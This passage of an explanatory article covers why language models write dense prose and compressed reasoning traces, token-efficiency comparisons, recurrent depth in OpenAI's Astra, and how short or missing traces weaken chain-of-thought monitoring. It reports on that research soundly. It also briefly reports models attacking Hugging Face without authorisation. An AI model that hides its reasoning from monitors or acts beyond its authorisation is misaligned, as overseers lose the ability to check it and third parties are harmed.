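| Clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The object comes before its verb, and no word marks the start of the clause |
| Verb made from a noun | "calendar it" | The reader expects a noun |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The subject doesn't fit the verb's usual meaning |
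| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| Related words far apart | "Class time, where a total blackout policy would apply under Policy 1, remains" | The reader has to remember "time" until "remains" |
| Rare word sequences | "reader-patience budget" | Each word is hard to predict |

Stacked nouns can also make a phrase ambiguous. The headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim" can mean that the squad helps a person bitten by a dog or that it helps a dog bite someone. "Squad Helps Victim of Dog Bite" has only the first meaning but is one word longer.

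All nine large models used rare word sequences more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs normally used for living things. Most also put related words further apart, strung more nouns together and, in conversation, left out "that" more often. But the human figures for the first two features come only from the essays by students in grades 6 to 12. These students may write more predictably than adults, so the comparison could exaggerate how unusual the models are.

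A second comparison used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back. This keeps the meaning roughly the same but changes the wording, so if a feature becomes rarer, the content probably didn't require it. Rare word pairs became less common for almost all the large models in every setting. Verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and clauses without "that" also mostly became less common. Clauses with "that" became more common, which suggests that the models had been leaving out "that" where it was optional.

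Translation software favours common phrasing, so it would probably remove rare word pairs from a novelist's sentences as well. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the drop in rare word pairs. The small Llama models changed little. Among the Olmo models, the change grew from the base version to the one trained to follow instructions, and again to the one trained to reason, which changed as much as the large commercial models. The later stages of training seem to cause the change.

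The trend isn't inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, although the 95% intervals overlapped in all but eight.

*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Clark and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to predict reading times for human texts and for AI rewrites. The rewrites had a higher predicted time per word, but they were shorter on average (496 words against 511), so their predicted total reading time was slightly lower. On this estimate, denser prose adds no reading time overall, but the study didn't time real readers.

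### What a penalty on length can do

Clark and colleagues suggest that models learn dense English because training for maths and code rewards correct answers and brevity rather than clear communication. To test whether a length penalty could have this effect, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. The reward for a sentence *y* was

R = c × f − λ × |y|

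where c is 1 if the sentence is correct, f is 1 if it is properly formatted, |y| is its length in tokens and λ is the penalty per token. Many of the events could be expressed in two ways, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong", which is one token longer. People use both, and they are more likely to include "that" when the next words are hard to predict.

A second setting, β, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. In theory, ideal training multiplies the odds of the shorter version by e^(λΔ/β), where Δ is the number of tokens saved. The table applies this formula, with the experiment's value of β = 0.04, to a model that starts with no preference and can save one token.

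| Penalty per token (λ) | Odds multiplied by | Predicted share of short versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 12.2 | 92% |

With β = 0, only the length of training limits the shift. At this setting, every penalty led the models to omit "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions they were trained on. With β = 0.04, the omission rate rose more gradually.

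The habit spread to similar phrases that were not in the training data, such as "was sure (that)" and "so (that)". Of four unrelated wording choices, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only with β = 0. The models did not start replacing "in order to" with "to", although that would have saved two tokens.

A length penalty can make a model leave out optional words regardless of context. This fits the large models' habit of dropping "that", but it doesn't explain all the features of their prose. "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" is longer than "The conversation keeps going in circles", so saving tokens can't be the reason. Models may have learned such figures of speech because human or automated graders preferred lively writing. They may also have picked up some habits from text by other models. Clark and colleagues could not observe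 the commercial models during training. They also cite earlier work in which training on human preferences rewarded longer responses.

### The dispute over odd reasoning traces

Some reasoning traces are much stranger than these replies. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 0.55% of reasoning tokens in a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% in GPT-5.

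Some researchers think the odd reasoning traces are a form of compression. Reinforcement learning often makes reasoning longer and therefore more expensive, and a length penalty is an obvious remedy. Many of the odd traces resemble hurried notes without filler words. Compression could also explain the foreign words, since they often made sense in the surrounding English and might have been shorter than the English ones.

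A small informal test in 2025 compared two versions of Qwen3-4B on the same prompts, one trained with reinforcement learning to reason and one trained only to follow instructions. The first version's reasoning had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token than the second version's output, based on how often each token occurred. Lower entropy means the tokens were more predictable, whereas packing more information into each token should make them less predictable.

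This is weak evidence against compression. The test ignored context, which also affects how much information a token carries, and ordinary answers may use a wider range of words for style. Reasoning can also fit many steps into few tokens and still have low entropy, because terse arithmetic uses only a few digits and signs. A better test would measure entropy at many points during one model's training. If the model first dropped decorative words and then began to compress its reasoning, entropy would fall and later rise.

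Other researchers attribute the unusual language to drift. Models can earn a reward for correct answers without using ordinary English, so words can take on new uses by accident. Brevity can't explain the repetition, because writing "disclaim" twice takes more tokens than writing it once. Researchers who compared versions of o3 report that most of the repetition appeared after safety training, whereas some words had acquired unusual meanings before it. The repetition and the unusual meanings may therefore have different causes.

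The shorthand may also imitate human notes in the models' training text. If so, it would look efficient without being the shortest code available. A model trained on its predecessor's traces could then inherit the style, which might explain why traces from different companies differ so much.

It's hard to tell which style models would develop if developers didn't shape their reasoning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples. Its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek started R1's training with readable examples. Other companies may do something similar without saying so.

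### Shorthand in Claude's reasoning

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are the same network with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5's reasoning as "somewhat denser" than that of earlier models and harder to interpret, with more jargon.

Anthropic also used other Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes Anthropic's report that in a few training tasks, the model's reasoning became illegible after it had worked for a long time, and it began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis.

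The most extreme case was a card puzzle, on which most of the long traces gradually became incomprehensible. NashTech, a software company, reproduces a fragment on its blog that includes this:

K♣→t2 ⟸ t2-dug ⟸ 4♥3♣→5♣

Someone who knows solitaire can guess that the note means the king of clubs can move to column 2 once that column is empty, and that emptying it requires moving the four of hearts and the three of clubs onto the five of clubs. As the theorem about context predicts, an efficient note can look meaningless to a reader who can't see the cards. But the notation may not save many tokens if the tokenizer splits the unusual symbols.

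Anthropic presents this transcript as an extreme example, and it comes from training, not a customer's conversation. The traces that users post online are also anecdotes, since people tend to share the strangest ones. They can show that a model sometimes writes this way, but not how often.

Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, shows a milder version of this. *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model produced somewhat more illegible thinking than other recent models. This was mostly occasional "highly-compressed reasoning" that was hard to follow rather than impossible to understand.

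Anthropic recommends the opposite style for replies to users. The sample instructions for Fable 5 in its prompting guide include the sentence "Being readable and being concise are different things, and readability matters more." Under these instructions, the model should keep its output short by being selective about what to include.

### How many tokens models use per problem

In 2025, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared commercial models with open ones, whose weights anyone can download. The open models typically used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens. The gap was widest on trivial questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, where one family of open models used up to 10 times as many tokens as the commercial models that used the fewest.

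One maths problem describes six apple trees whose numbers of apples rise in equal steps, with the largest number double the smallest and a total of 990. DeepSeek R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens on it, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. In the published traces, both correctly find that the largest number is 220.

The gpt-oss trace uses clipped English that is easy to read, such as "Sum = 990. Find max." It also checks the result only briefly, whereas R1 continues for more than 30 lines after finding the result. Much of the saving therefore comes from less checking rather than denser language.

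Nous Research found that commercial models used fewer tokens with each version, while newer DeepSeek and Qwen models used more than older ones. The commercial companies were probably trying to reduce costs. The comparison used only five trivial questions, six maths problems and a few logic puzzles, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

The table shows what Clark and colleagues paid to run each model on the same five software projects, which gives a rough idea of how newer models compare.

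| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of five coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $22.00 | $6.49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $22.00 | $12.35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $55.00 | $39.98 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $27.50 | $53.53 |

Opus 5.5 was 20% cheaper per token than Opus 5, but its sessions cost 77% less, so it probably processed far fewer tokens. These costs include input and the simulated user. Clark and colleagues didn't compare how many bugs each model fixed, so the cheaper sessions may have involved less work.

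Token counts from different models aren't directly comparable, because their tokenizers split text differently. Nous Research found that open models averaged about 3 to 3.4 characters per token. At those rates, the same 10,000-character trace would be 3,333 tokens for one model and 2,941 for another, a difference of 13%. This difference is far too small to explain the gap between R1 and gpt-oss, but it could explain many of the smaller gaps.

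Outsiders can't correct for this by counting characters in most commercial models, because the companies hide the full reasoning trace. Nous Research could see only about 0.3 characters per token OpenAI billed. Cost and time per solved problem are better measures for a customer, although they also reflect the company's prices and hardware.

### Recurrent depth and OpenAI's Astra

Token counts also exclude any calculation that a model does without writing. Recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, increases that calculation by running some of the network's layers several times for each token. For example, a 30-layer network that runs its middle 10 layers three times applies 50 layers of calculation before writing each token, with no more weights to store.

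With recurrent depth, each pass still ends in an ordinary token, whereas continuous thoughts replace written tokens. The loops add computation to each pass, so any saving must come from using a smaller network or writing fewer tokens.

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* linked a new technique in GPT-6 Astra to less visible reasoning. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development had identified the technique as recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, didn't deny this, replying that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

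Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that OpenAI researchers also said the company had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. Astra therefore probably uses some recurrent depth, but these statements don't establish which layers repeat or how often. Six days after Astra's release, Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

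A factor of two could matter. In He and colleagues' experiments with shuffled objects, small eight-layer models tracked more than three times as many shuffles in one pass as four-layer ones, though longer lists still required written steps.

OpenAI has published more about Astra's behaviour than about its design. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, at the medium reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning traces are substantially shorter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol and more often empty or nearly empty. With reasoning switched off, Astra can complete many more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can complete without written reasoning may be about ten times as long as before, measured by the time a person would need.

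It's not clear how much recurrent depth contributed to this. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause Astra's greater ability to control what its traces contain, but that is a separate matter from their length. Pachocki (2026) says in *An Alien Mind* that models need less written reasoning because better pretraining has made them more capable without it. Extra depth could have the same effect. Separating the two would require a version of Astra without the loops.

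### Why people want to read the reasoning

Developers read traces to look for mistakes and also to check whether a model intended to do something wrong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls this a unique but imperfect opportunity for safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the paper.

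*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists drift away from legible English and a shift to reasoning in vectors among the threats to monitoring models by reading their reasoning. A reader can use the question to expand terse wording such as "Sum = 990. Find max." into full sentences, but has nothing to expand if the model never writes the step.

OpenAI's tests suggest that missing text is the larger problem with Astra. In these tests, a second model reads a trace and judges, for example, whether a hint influenced the answer. The score is the share of real cases it detects multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. Astra's traces scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the overall gap to short traces that omit or weaken the evidence, and the gap narrowed for longer traces. Two of the tests still showed a gap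 at greater lengths, and vaguer wording also contributed in one set of coding tasks.

Critics of recurrent depth told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They said that if other companies took the method further, models might eventually do all their reasoning where people cannot read it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading traces had been one of the few ways to reconstruct a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation.

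Pachocki replied that OpenAI cares deeply about being able to monitor reasoning and that the main difficulties don't depend on architecture. In his essay, he adds that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other models. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free from training pressure. This would be a problem even if every trace were written in full English sentences.

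The reader judged Astra more accurately than GPT-5.6 Sol when it was given only their actions and answers, but generally less accurately when it was given everything. OpenAI is also investigating monitors that use a network's internal activity instead of its text. Astra also appears to behave better, with about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

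None of this fully replaces readable reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and says the company needs ways to check a model beyond reading its trace. In the system card, OpenAI commits not to let reasoning become even harder to monitor, beyond a limit, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to unfamiliar situations.
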